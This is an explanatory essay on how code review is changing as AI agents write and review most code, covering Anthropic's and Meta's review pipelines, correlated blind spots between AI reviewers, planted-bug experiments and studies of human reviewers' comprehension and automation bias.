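Anthropic gave up offline use in Scion partly because Scion's main user is an AI. A Scion engineer explained on Hacker News that Claude is by far the heaviest user and always online, so offline support "just wasn't important to do". But the design is older than coding agents. *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke* (typesanitizer) points to a 2017 talk in which a Facebook engineer described moving history queries to the server. *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke* (sunshowers, 2026), written by a developer who helped build Facebook's server, Mononoke, argues that Scion copied Mononoke's entire data model. Facebook had people writing its code and ran into much the same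 limits, so the size of the repository probably explains the move to a server better than the needs of agents do.

Anthropic also changed its merge rules. It merges about 21 changes a minute, so some 200 others go in during a ten-minute test run, and the results apply to an outdated version of the code. TechSpot reports that the company therefore relies more on testing after the merge and before the software goes live. A person reviewing a change before the merge may have no test results for the code as it will run.

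### More code or different rules

People may read a smaller share of the code because there is more of it, or because the team no longer requires anyone to read it before it is merged. The team needs more reviewers or fewer merges in the first case, and can restore the requirement in the second.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the growth in pull requests alone could account for most of the fall in the share that people commented on. Before the change, people commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests. Afterwards, there were 1.5 times as many reviewers and 310 pull requests for every 100 before. If each reviewer had commented on as many pull requests as before, together they would have commented on about 59 of the 310, or 19%. The actual figure was 21%. The same calculation predicts that people would have reviewed only 43% in any form, but they reviewed 68%, so each reviewer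 handled more changes than before, mostly by approving them without comment.

The arithmetic doesn't rule out that the rules had an effect. AI review spread through the whole company around the time of the order to double output, and late in the study the company began to approve some pull requests automatically. Reviewers might have commented more if an AI tool had not reviewed the code first. Nearly everyone got the AI reviewers at once, so the study had no comparison group and cannot separate their effect from that of the extra volume.

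Bodkin and colleagues can't separate the two either, because their published comparison sorts pull requests by signs of AI use and by how much the account submits, not by the project's merge rules. Anthropic changed its models, its review tool, its version control and the timing of its tests within a few months. Neither study compared repositories with and without context files, new linters or rearranged code, so there is no direct evidence on whether those changes make people read less.

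Reshaping seems likely to have an indirect effect, though, because when it raises agents' output, the same reviewers have more to read, as in the invented team that read 900 changes both before and after. To measure the effect of the rules alone, a company could turn on automatic approval in a random half of its repositories and compare the two halves at the same number of pull requests per reviewer.

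He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, decide in advance which changes may merge without a person, and track the code that people no longer review. A team can track this code with data it already has, by listing the changes made to each file since a person last commented on a change to it. An auditor with only one day could start with the listed files that handle money or passwords.

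## Review by other agents, with people on selected changes

The team that builds Claude Code decides in advance which changes may merge without a person. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) describes a process in which Claude writes about 90% of the code and does most of the reading. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. Human review before a merge is optional in OpenAI's agent-built repository, but some changes to Claude Code still need one or two people.

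### From the author's machine to release

Review begins before the pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter and shows the output. Another agent then reviews the diff without seeing the conversation that produced the code. Claude has usually reviewed and corrected the change at least once before anyone asks a person to look at it.

The required automatic checks on the pull request cover types, tests on several platforms, and packaging, and any failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and findings that pass the vote appear on the pull request in order of severity. A separate review covers security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.

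Anthropic began selling its bug-hunting code reviewer in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. After Anthropic started using the tool, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

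A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must review the change. Changes to some parts of the code always need human review. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the automatic checks, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

Anthropic's customers can now set up something similar. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports the November launch of a beta set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub. In March, Anthropic had called approval "still a human call", but its *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository, and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the tool uses the strictest. It reads the policy from the repository's default branch, so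 a pull request should not be able to loosen the rules for its own approval.

An approved change enters a merge queue, which reruns the checks with that change applied to the latest version of the code. Suppose one agent renames the shop's discount function while another adds a page that uses the old name. Each change passes its tests alone, but together they break the shop. The queue would catch this because it tests the later change on top of the earlier one.

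After the merge, a flag controls the new code, so the feature can be turned on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers on the latest version, and finally those on the stable version. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

More review is not always better. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and paddo reports that the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Acting on review comments can also break working code. Imbue (2026), an AI company, had one agent review 15 working solutions and another fix the issues it raised. The reviewer raised issues with eight, and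 one of those stopped working because the fixing agent changed more than the comment called for.

### Fewer reverts per change, more in total

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Total reverts may have risen or fallen, since both published figures are minimums. If the number of pull requests exactly doubled, a 40% fall in the share would have increased total reverts by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), while a fall of more than 50% would have reduced them.

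These are the company's own figures, and it sells both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it. There was no comparison group, and Anthropic's models were changing too, so the review process may have caused little of the fall.

The revert rate also leaves out faults that the team handles by turning off a flag, so a team that got better at using flags would report fewer reverts for the same number of faults. Wang says the team also watches incidents, which covers some of this gap. Both measures concern errors that reach users, and neither shows how well a person could find an error in the code.

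### Why a second model is not an independent check

Every reviewing agent in the process is Claude, as paddo points out. The value of another reviewer depends on how often it catches what the previous one missed:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed)

The vertical bar means "given that". If reviewers A and B are independent, the last term is B's usual miss rate. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors would then together miss 4%.

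Now suppose both are copies of one model, and the model can't detect 10% of errors because it lacks some fact or has it wrong. Each copy misses all of those errors and one in nine of the rest, so its overall miss rate is still 20%. But the chance that both copies miss an error is now about 11% (10% + 90% × 1/81). When A misses an error, B also misses it 56% of the time.

| Number of reviewers | Errors all of them miss, out of 1,000, if independent | Errors all of them miss, out of 1,000, with a shared blind spot |
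|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 100 |

When reviewers share a blind spot, the second reviewer helps a good deal, the third helps a little, and any more add almost nothing. A fresh context can stop a reviewer from inheriting the assumptions in the author's conversation, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Voting removes false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that no agent reported.

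Anthropic has published one figure that approximates the conditional probability in the formula. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites a retrospective analysis which found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Those bugs had already got past whatever people and tests were in place, so the AI reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of what the other checks missed. Stopping a third of such incidents would still be very useful, and the reviewer's miss rate on ordinary bugs is probably much lower.

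Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, but a reviewer could have the same low rate and still miss most bugs.

### Experiments with planted bugs

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) looked directly for shared blind spots in three small experiments. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug per function. AI models reviewed every function five times, with no specification to compare it with.

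In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. The next five bugs broke conventions of particular trades, such as how investors calculate a share of a company. Claude found three of them in every review and another in four out of five reviews. It never found the last one, a wrong method of estimating interest rates between known values. Each time, it raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

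The last experiment used four reviewing tools on a new set of specialised bugs. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

| Subject of the planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's ID number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
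| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex each missed bugs 40% of the time. They missed the same two bugs in every review, so adding Codex to Claude left the miss rate at 40%. If their misses had been independent, the combined rate would have been 16%. Gemini missed bugs only 20% of the time, but it missed half of what Claude missed. Adding it to Claude would have cut the miss rate from 40% to 20%, compared with 8% if their misses had been independent.

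The aircraft bug swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. Claude missed the bug in all five reviews and each time stated the swapped times as the official rule. If five copies of Claude had voted on Gemini's correct finding, they would probably have rejected it.

Five functions are far too few to estimate how often this happens in real code, and Zietsman chose them to test the hypothesis. The models are now old, and two of the four tools run on Anthropic's models. Small clues also affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas bug in all five reviews until Zietsman removed an unused import that hinted at the answer. Zietsman's tests, based on a written specification, caught every bug in all three experiments, but that comparison is unfair because Zietsman already knew where the bugs were and wrote the tests to target them.

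More recent evidence comes from paddo's logs from September and October 2026. In 51 cases, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed, and in 29 of them the other model found at least one serious bug. For example, Codex and Grok each found that the program counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out. The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Claude also judged whether the other models' findings were real. It discarded about a quarter of them, and these may have included real bugs of the kind it tends to miss.

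A model from another company therefore seems worth adding, but it has no access to a team's private decisions. If nobody wrote down where the shop's discount starts, Claude, Codex and Gemini could all approve "greater than", and so could a person who had never spoken to the owner. Zietsman makes a similar point about unpublished internal policies, and argues that teams should write executable specifications first and use AI review for what those can't cover.

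### When the classifier rates a risky change as safe

Meta has published more detail than Anthropic about how it selects changes for people to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes automatically. One model estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. An AI reviewer then reads the code and accepts the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every edit is a safe kind, such as removing unused code. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. For automated tasks with a good record, the limit rises to the safest 50%. A task needs 60 days without an incident to be eligible, and Meta can pause automation for any use that causes problems.

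Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If a company makes 10,000 changes, 20 of which would cause incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes would include 12 of those 20, and the other 9,000 would include 8. If people read only the flagged changes, those 8 would merge without a person reading them unless another check stopped them. RADAR's limits are stricter than those in the example, so it should let fewer incident-causing changes through.

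RADAR's changes cause incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes, and Meta reverts them a third as often. But Meta picked these changes because they were low-risk. In the invented example, unflagged changes cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of flagged ones (0.09% against 1.2%) before any review. The published ratios therefore show that Meta is good at finding safe changes, but not that AI review is as good as a person at checking the same change.

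Suppose the online shop adopts the Claude Code team's process, and an agent raises the retry limit for payments from 3 to 5. The number is in a general file of network settings, so the rule that billing code always needs a person doesn't apply. The classifier requires no approval because only one digit changed. The tests pass because the pretend payment provider never loses a reply. The AI reviewer might check whether payment requests carry an ID, but that code isn't in the diff. Employees try the new version first, but make too few payments to hit the problem. Then the real provider loses some replies, and the shop can take the same payment up to six times instead of four. The team can restore the old limit within minutes, but it still has to find and refund the affected customers.

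A risk classifier and an AI reviewer may also miss the same faulty changes. Suppose 20 faulty changes get past the AI reviewer, people read the 30% of changes that the classifier selects, and they notice half of the faulty ones they read. If the classifier selects no better than chance, people see 6 of the faulty changes and catch 3. A good classifier might select 16 of the 20, and people would catch 8. But the faulty changes that got past the AI reviewer may well be the ones that look harmless, and if the classifier selects only 2 of them, people catch 1.

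According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. A team could run the same incidents through its classifier and count how many it would have sent to a person. That test covers only faults that somebody noticed. To find others, the team could also send people a random 2% of the changes classified as "no person". If there were 1,000 such changes a week, people would read about 20 of them. If one in 200 contains a serious error that a reader would spot, the team would find about five in a year and learn what its classifier tends to underrate.

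### How reviewers choose where to look

People have to choose which changes to review closely even without a classifier. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. When asked how they ration their attention, 57% said they concentrate on certain things within a pull request, 41% size it up before deciding whether to review it in depth, wait or skip it, and 36% decide how closely to look based on risk. Interviewees also described putting off changes that don't build yet and prioritizing authors who work on critical parts of the product.

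Reviewers used to check code less closely when it came from colleagues who usually wrote working code. That cue has become less reliable, because reviewers often can't tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's. Few reviewers have time for that. In the survey, 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said it had become less common.

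Some developers let AI direct their attention, with 25% using it to pick out parts of a pull request and 13% to choose between pull requests. Newman and colleagues warn that this may make reviewers worse at finding defects on their own. A person who looks only where the AI points will also tend to miss what it missed, which loses much of the benefit of human review. The developers seem aware of the risk. Although 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on it.

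AI review also did not seem to solve the problem of volume. Developers who used it were no more likely to find the workload manageable and were slightly more likely to report difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. These are self-reports from the 9% of invited developers who responded, so they are better evidence of reviewers' habits than of which habits catch errors.

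GitHub added an AI reviewer to Copilot in February 2025. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used GitHub's records to compare the workloads of 689 maintainers of open-source Python projects who started using it with those of 1,902 who did not, before and after adoption. Maintainers with the AI reviewer went on to handle about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. A maintainer who saw both average increases would have about 25% more comments to deal with.

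The number of pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below the level in the comparison group, while the number from bots kept rising. At any given moment, an open pull request from a human account was about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, whereas one from a bot was about 21% less likely. The speed advantage was also smaller for larger pull requests.

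Most of these bots follow fixed rules, such as updating a library when a new version appears, so the results may not apply to coding agents. Maintainers also chose whether to use the reviewer, and some may have used it because they expected more work. Xu and colleagues did not count defects, so faster merging could mean that Copilot helped people check the code or that it made them less careful.

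### Whether a person should read every line

Some organisations still require human review of every change. Newman and colleagues give the examples of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and Debian, which makes a free operating system. Both cite security and the need for someone to be responsible. A named person who must answer for a change has a reason to look at it, and an investigator knows whom to ask. The rule would lose most of its value if reviewers approved changes without examining them, and the rise in silent approvals at the company told to double its output suggests that many could be doing so.

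Wang and co-authors call the question "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Osmani, who acknowledges a stake because he helps build a coding tool, cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. He also thinks code that fails in production often looks fine in the diff. Both points are fair, but 14% of 570 is about 80 comments, and a few of those could have prevented serious incidents. The case against line-by-line reading would weaken considerably if experienced engineers read a random sample of previously unread changes and kept finding serious errors.

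Osmani still wants a person to be responsible for every decision to release a change. He thinks how much of the code that person must read depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure. By this standard, the shop could leave the colour of a button to agents but should probably have someone read the payment code.

Under *SCOPE*, a proposed model of review, the team decides before anyone writes the code how closely to check a change. The decision depends on the risk and on how much the team needs a shared understanding of the change, so even a safe change can deserve a reader if many people will build on it. Deciding early also keeps the team from skipping a careful review just because the diff looks tidy. The team records its reasons and can revise them later, which would help an auditor who wants to know why nobody read a particular file. Teams in an early evaluation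 predicted that two or three of SCOPE's four stages would be enough for many changes. Selecting changes for review this way would offer little protection if incidents mostly came from changes that teams had rated as low-risk.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can now do everything human review is for. In Monperrus's view, people approve agents' code because it looks right and passes the tests, so requiring their approval gives false assurance and delays the work. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The paper presents no new experiment, and some of its claims are too strong. It describes agents' reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take about 20 minutes, and Amazon Q found the same planted bug in only two of five reviews. Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of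 fault it tends to write, and recommends requiring agreement between agents that run on different models. In the planted-bug experiment, this rule would have caught the aircraft bug but not the medical one.

The software company StrongDM goes further and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Probably the best argument for this ban is that a team that knows nobody will read the code has to develop good specifications, realistic tests and quick rollback, while a team with a human approver can neglect them because it believes someone checked. Evidence that human reviewers would catch errors these measures miss would count against the ban.

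Public data on code review can't settle the dispute yet, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for code written by people. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The Claude Code team's target is ambiguous in the same way, because the one person it calls for can be the author.

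A strict ban on people reading code would also make errors that the reviewing agents miss harder to detect. A team that lets people skip most changes can still have someone read a random sample to find those errors. Under a ban, the team learns about them only when something breaks or a customer complains.

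## Whether readers still understand the code and catch errors

Reading a random sample of changes helps only if the readers notice the faults in it. In the formula for escaped errors, d is the chance that they notice a fault, which was 50% in the invented example. Researchers can measure d by planting faults in code, asking people to look for them and counting how many they find.

### Planted faults in familiar and unfamiliar code

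*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared code that people had written themselves, code they had produced with an AI and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each received three short Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice from customer type and order size. They solved one by hand and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Their solutions had to pass a set of tests.

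The researchers then put four small faults into each of a participant's two solutions and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the faults by reading. Until then, they did not know that the researchers would test their understanding.

| | Own code | Code produced with the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
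| Share of marked lines that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Found faults that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The clearest difference is between code people had never seen and code they had written by hand or with a chatbot. Prompting a chatbot, judging its answer and fitting it into a program evidently teaches people a good deal about the code. The difference between handwritten and chatbot code is less certain. After adjusting for task and experience, Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 22% less time per fault in handwritten code than in chatbot code, but the true figure could be from 1% to 38%.

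The chatbot cut the average time to write a solution from about 25 minutes to 15, and searching for faults afterwards took only half a minute longer. But people missed 20% of the faults in code they had produced with the chatbot, compared with 11.5% in code they wrote themselves. Those who kept more of the generated lines, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, including one who considered the work done once the tests passed.

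The figures probably exaggerate how much it helps to have written the code. The researchers put errors into working code, so a participant who remembered it could notice that a line had changed. Real errors are often there from the start. If a programmer at the online shop wrongly believes that the discount starts above £100 and types "greater than", the line will match their memory and look correct. The programs were also tiny, and nobody used an agent.

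An auditor is reading code they haven't seen before, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but AI changes how well the author knows the code. Suppose the author checks each change before a colleague reviews it, the detection rates in the table apply, and the two people miss faults independently. About 4% of the faults in handwritten code would get past both people (0.115 × 0.331), compared with about 7% in chatbot code (0.200 × 0.331). If an agent did all the work and the author knows the code no better than a stranger, about 11% would get past both (0.331 × 0.331).

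Working with agents may resemble that last case. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent did much worse on questions about their own code and its purpose than those who used a chatbot.

### Reading with an AI's review in hand

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI's comments help people find more problems in code. Twenty-nine developers, nearly all working professionals, completed 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. One problem was a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Most of the others concerned structure or documentation rather than wrong results.

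Reviewers began a third of the reviews with nothing to work from and a third with comments by GPT-4. They began the rest with a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers had prepared but presented as an AI's work.

| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of planted problems in the final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
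| Different lines that all the reviews together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added very little to them. They mostly looked at the code the AI had commented on. Their reports were longer, but two outside developers judged GPT-4's extra issues less serious than the planted ones. Neither kind of AI review saved time, because people still had to read each comment and check it against the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

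GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current AI reviewer would find more errors. People using it would then find more too, since those given the complete list passed on nearly all of it. But the experiment suggests that people mostly relay what the AI has found. If the AI catches 80% of the errors, a human reviewer is valuable for catching the other 20%, which are in the places the AI's review has led them away from. Tufano and colleagues did not test a good but imperfect AI, so it is unknown how many of the remaining errors reviewers would catch.

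The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. People with this bias may follow wrong advice or overlook problems the system did not flag. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own. Research on other kinds of AI advice supports the idea. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people are less likely to rely too much on an AI's recommendation if they are asked to decide before seeing it. But the reviewer then can't use the AI to save effort, even though an overloaded team wanted it for that reason.

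### Labels, prompts and explanations

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code seems to make them slower without making them more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants.

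Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, about 15 seconds (60%) longer for one 25-line passage. Their eyes jumped the same distance between points as before. Short jumps indicate line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that the reviewers were no more thorough, although many of them said they had been. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many the reviewers found. The extra time may have helped, since earlier work they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

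The interviews suggest that reviewers find it harder to tell whether odd code is deliberate when an AI wrote it. One reviewer said that odd, complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI just looks strange. Reviewers who trusted AI more expected its logic to be right and concentrated on style, which would not help them catch a logic error such as "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to".

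The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it without being told to. Some treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth to check the code against it. This is modest evidence for keeping prompts and plans in the repository, since reviewers did consult a statement of intent when it was beside the code.

Explanations written by an AI are riskier. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on AI-assisted decisions in which explanations could make people rely too much on the AI, but reduced over-reliance when checking its answer was easy compared with doing the task unaided. For example, the claim that a 400-line change "preserves all pricing behaviour" is hard to check without reading the 400 lines. A reviewer can check in seconds that an order of exactly £100 still costs £90 if the agent includes the command that shows it. This suggests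 that teams should ask agents for short claims that reviewers can test, though the research covered decisions in general, not finding faults in code.

### The comparison between repositories

None of these experiments varied the design of the repository. Oertel and colleagues gave people a single function to search, Khojah and colleagues self-contained files, and Tufano and colleagues small programs. The results therefore don't show whether a context file, a decision log, strict layers or shorter files help a person catch an error. The effect on human readers is the central gap in the evidence on reshaping, because it is the only one of the three effects that can't be inferred from agents' success rates and counts of escaped errors.

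The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take one of Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs of clean and messy repositories, plant the same faults in both versions and randomly assign each reviewer to one version. In another pair, the only difference could be that one version has a decision log. By the usual calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d from 67% to 80% would require about 175 attempts to find a fault in each version. That would take 35 reviewers per version looking for five faults each, or somewhat more because one person's results tend to be alike.

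### Why some experiments find a loss and others don't

People who use AI may also learn less from the work, which would lower d later on. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that AI use impaired "conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". On average, the AI did not save a significant amount of time either.

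Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found no loss of understanding when programmers used an AI assistant. Fifteen graduate students each added a feature to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, then added another with GitHub Copilot. They worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but their scores on questions about the application were about the same (p = 0.59).

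The two experiments measured different things. Shen and Tamkin compared separate groups on a skill new to everyone, so people who let the AI write the code missed practice in the skill that the quiz tested. Qiao and colleagues compared the same people's knowledge of one application before and after they used Copilot. All of them used Copilot second, after half an hour in the code. That earlier time should have raised their scores, so the lack of change may hide a loss. With 15 students, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

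Neither measures how clear the finished code is to somebody else. AI-assisted code could be as easy for a stranger to extend as handwritten code, even if its author knows less about it. An auditor would want to know both how clear the code is and how well its author understands it, because clear code is easier to read and a knowledgeable author can answer questions about it.

How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, students who understood the application better went back 4.7 times as often as the others to inspect code after writing it. This is only a correlation, and the better students may simply have had better habits. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI, but those who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it.

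### Cognitive debt and the skill of supervising

Storey uses the term cognitive debt for a team's loss of shared understanding. Oertel and colleagues apply it to one person, whose debt is the difference between what they understand and what a given task requires. The debt therefore depends on the task. A programmer who has never read an online shop's payment code may have no trouble changing the colour of a button on the payment page, but has a large debt when trying to find out why customers report paying twice.

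Unlike messy code, this debt isn't visible in the repository. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, all the solutions had passed their tests before participants searched them for faults, yet participants understood some better than others. A team can therefore build up the debt while its tests pass and its CodeHealth score stays at 10. Researchers have not established whether the debt grows over time, as the word implies. In this experiment it was small, and participants eliminated it within minutes.

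In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people overseeing it lose their skills. By the same argument, agents and automatic checks remove the ordinary errors that code reviewers used to practise on, and leave them the rare and difficult ones. In the invented team that reshaped its repository, readers found errors less than half as often as before. Having less practice may by itself make them worse at finding errors, even if the code is as clear as it was.

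Shen and Tamkin's debugging findings fit this argument, but they come from a single session with a new library, not years of lost practice. More suggestive evidence comes from outside programming. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments, each with 172 people, who could hand part of a memory task to a computer or another aid. Doing so improved their immediate results but worsened their performance on a later, unexpected memory test. When people knew about the test in advance, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid.

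Practice may help too. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course in which the software puts small, realistic bugs into AI-generated code for students to find and repair. A company could similarly put a known fault into a few pull requests a month, and remove before the merge any that reviewers miss. This would give reviewers practice and let the company estimate its own d, which can't be calculated from revert rates.

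### Whether anyone needs a complete mental model

According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says in describing its review process that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. InfoQ's headline makes the stronger claim that nobody *needs* one. The weaker claim is unsurprising, since a person can't hold a large program in their head and couldn't when people wrote every line. But each part of a handwritten program once had an author who had thought it through, and people reviewing code they had written themselves found 88.5% of the planted faults.

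Wang and co-authors acknowledge that code review also builds a team's shared understanding of the code, but they judge their process by human approvals and comments, waiting time, reverts and incidents. A team could do well on all of these measures while its understanding of the code declined.

Other practitioners disagree about how much this matters. In *The last reader*, Ward (2026) reports no longer reading code and thinks the human code reader should retire. Ward's team has written down its standards for agents to apply, and people work mainly on ideas, research and plans. If a fault gets past the automatic checks, an agent repairs it and adds the missing check. Ward argues that readability is a standard meant for human readers, so teams can drop it once people stop reading code.

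That answer is weakest for damage that a quick repair can't undo, such as a theft of customer data. Ward replies that human reading is not a reliable safeguard there either, and cites a set of security flaws in the programming language PHP that were disclosed in October 2026 after going unrepaired for more than a decade. Researchers using AI models turned the flaws into working attacks. But in 2024 a PHP developer had already found signs of one of them while fixing a bug from an audit. Work on it stalled because no one could show a way to exploit it and other tasks came first. Human reading did find something, but the follow-up failed. Ward concedes that skilled people were directing the AI models.

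Some people inside AI companies sound less comfortable. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam of OpenAI writes that researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to "take true ownership" of work that models drive. Lopopolo also admits that he often loses track of his team's code, but he does not treat this as a reason to slow down.

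For each part of the software that could do serious harm, a team can ask whether somebody can explain how it works and predict what it will do in a case they have not seen. This is a more useful standard than requiring one person to understand all of the software, which is too strict, or requiring only that the tests pass, which is too loose.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which nobody has tried yet. Independent auditors would examine what the people responsible for a piece of work understand about it. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for research at the leading AI companies, and they consider ordinary software a promising extension.

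The auditors might choose work because it is important or new, because signs such as falling review rates suggest that nobody read it, or at random. Each audit covers a contribution with a single purpose, which can include hundreds of commits and many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much an AI did. The auditors study the code, documents and history before telling the contributors about the audit, then call a meeting at short notice.

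The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They can use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or supply an answer. They must also say if they learned something only after the work was finished. They need to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process thoroughly, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that fully.

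Suppose the shop holds such an audit after an agent raises the limit on payment retries from 3 to 5. A contributor who has read the decision log can explain that five retries outlast the provider's nightly restart. The auditor then asks what happens if the provider takes the money but its reply gets lost. Someone who has read only the log may say that nothing happens, but someone who understands the code will say that the program retries and can charge the customer twice, because its requests carry no ID. In one of the fictional cases that Bodkin and colleagues use to illustrate their grading, a team likewise answers well on the architecture but fails on a follow-up question.

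| Grade | When the auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | For every important aspect, at least one contributor can answer adequately | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical part, or an expert has left and nobody has caught up yet | A deadline for closing the gap |
| Failure | There is a critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part | Development of the work stops, and so does any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem |

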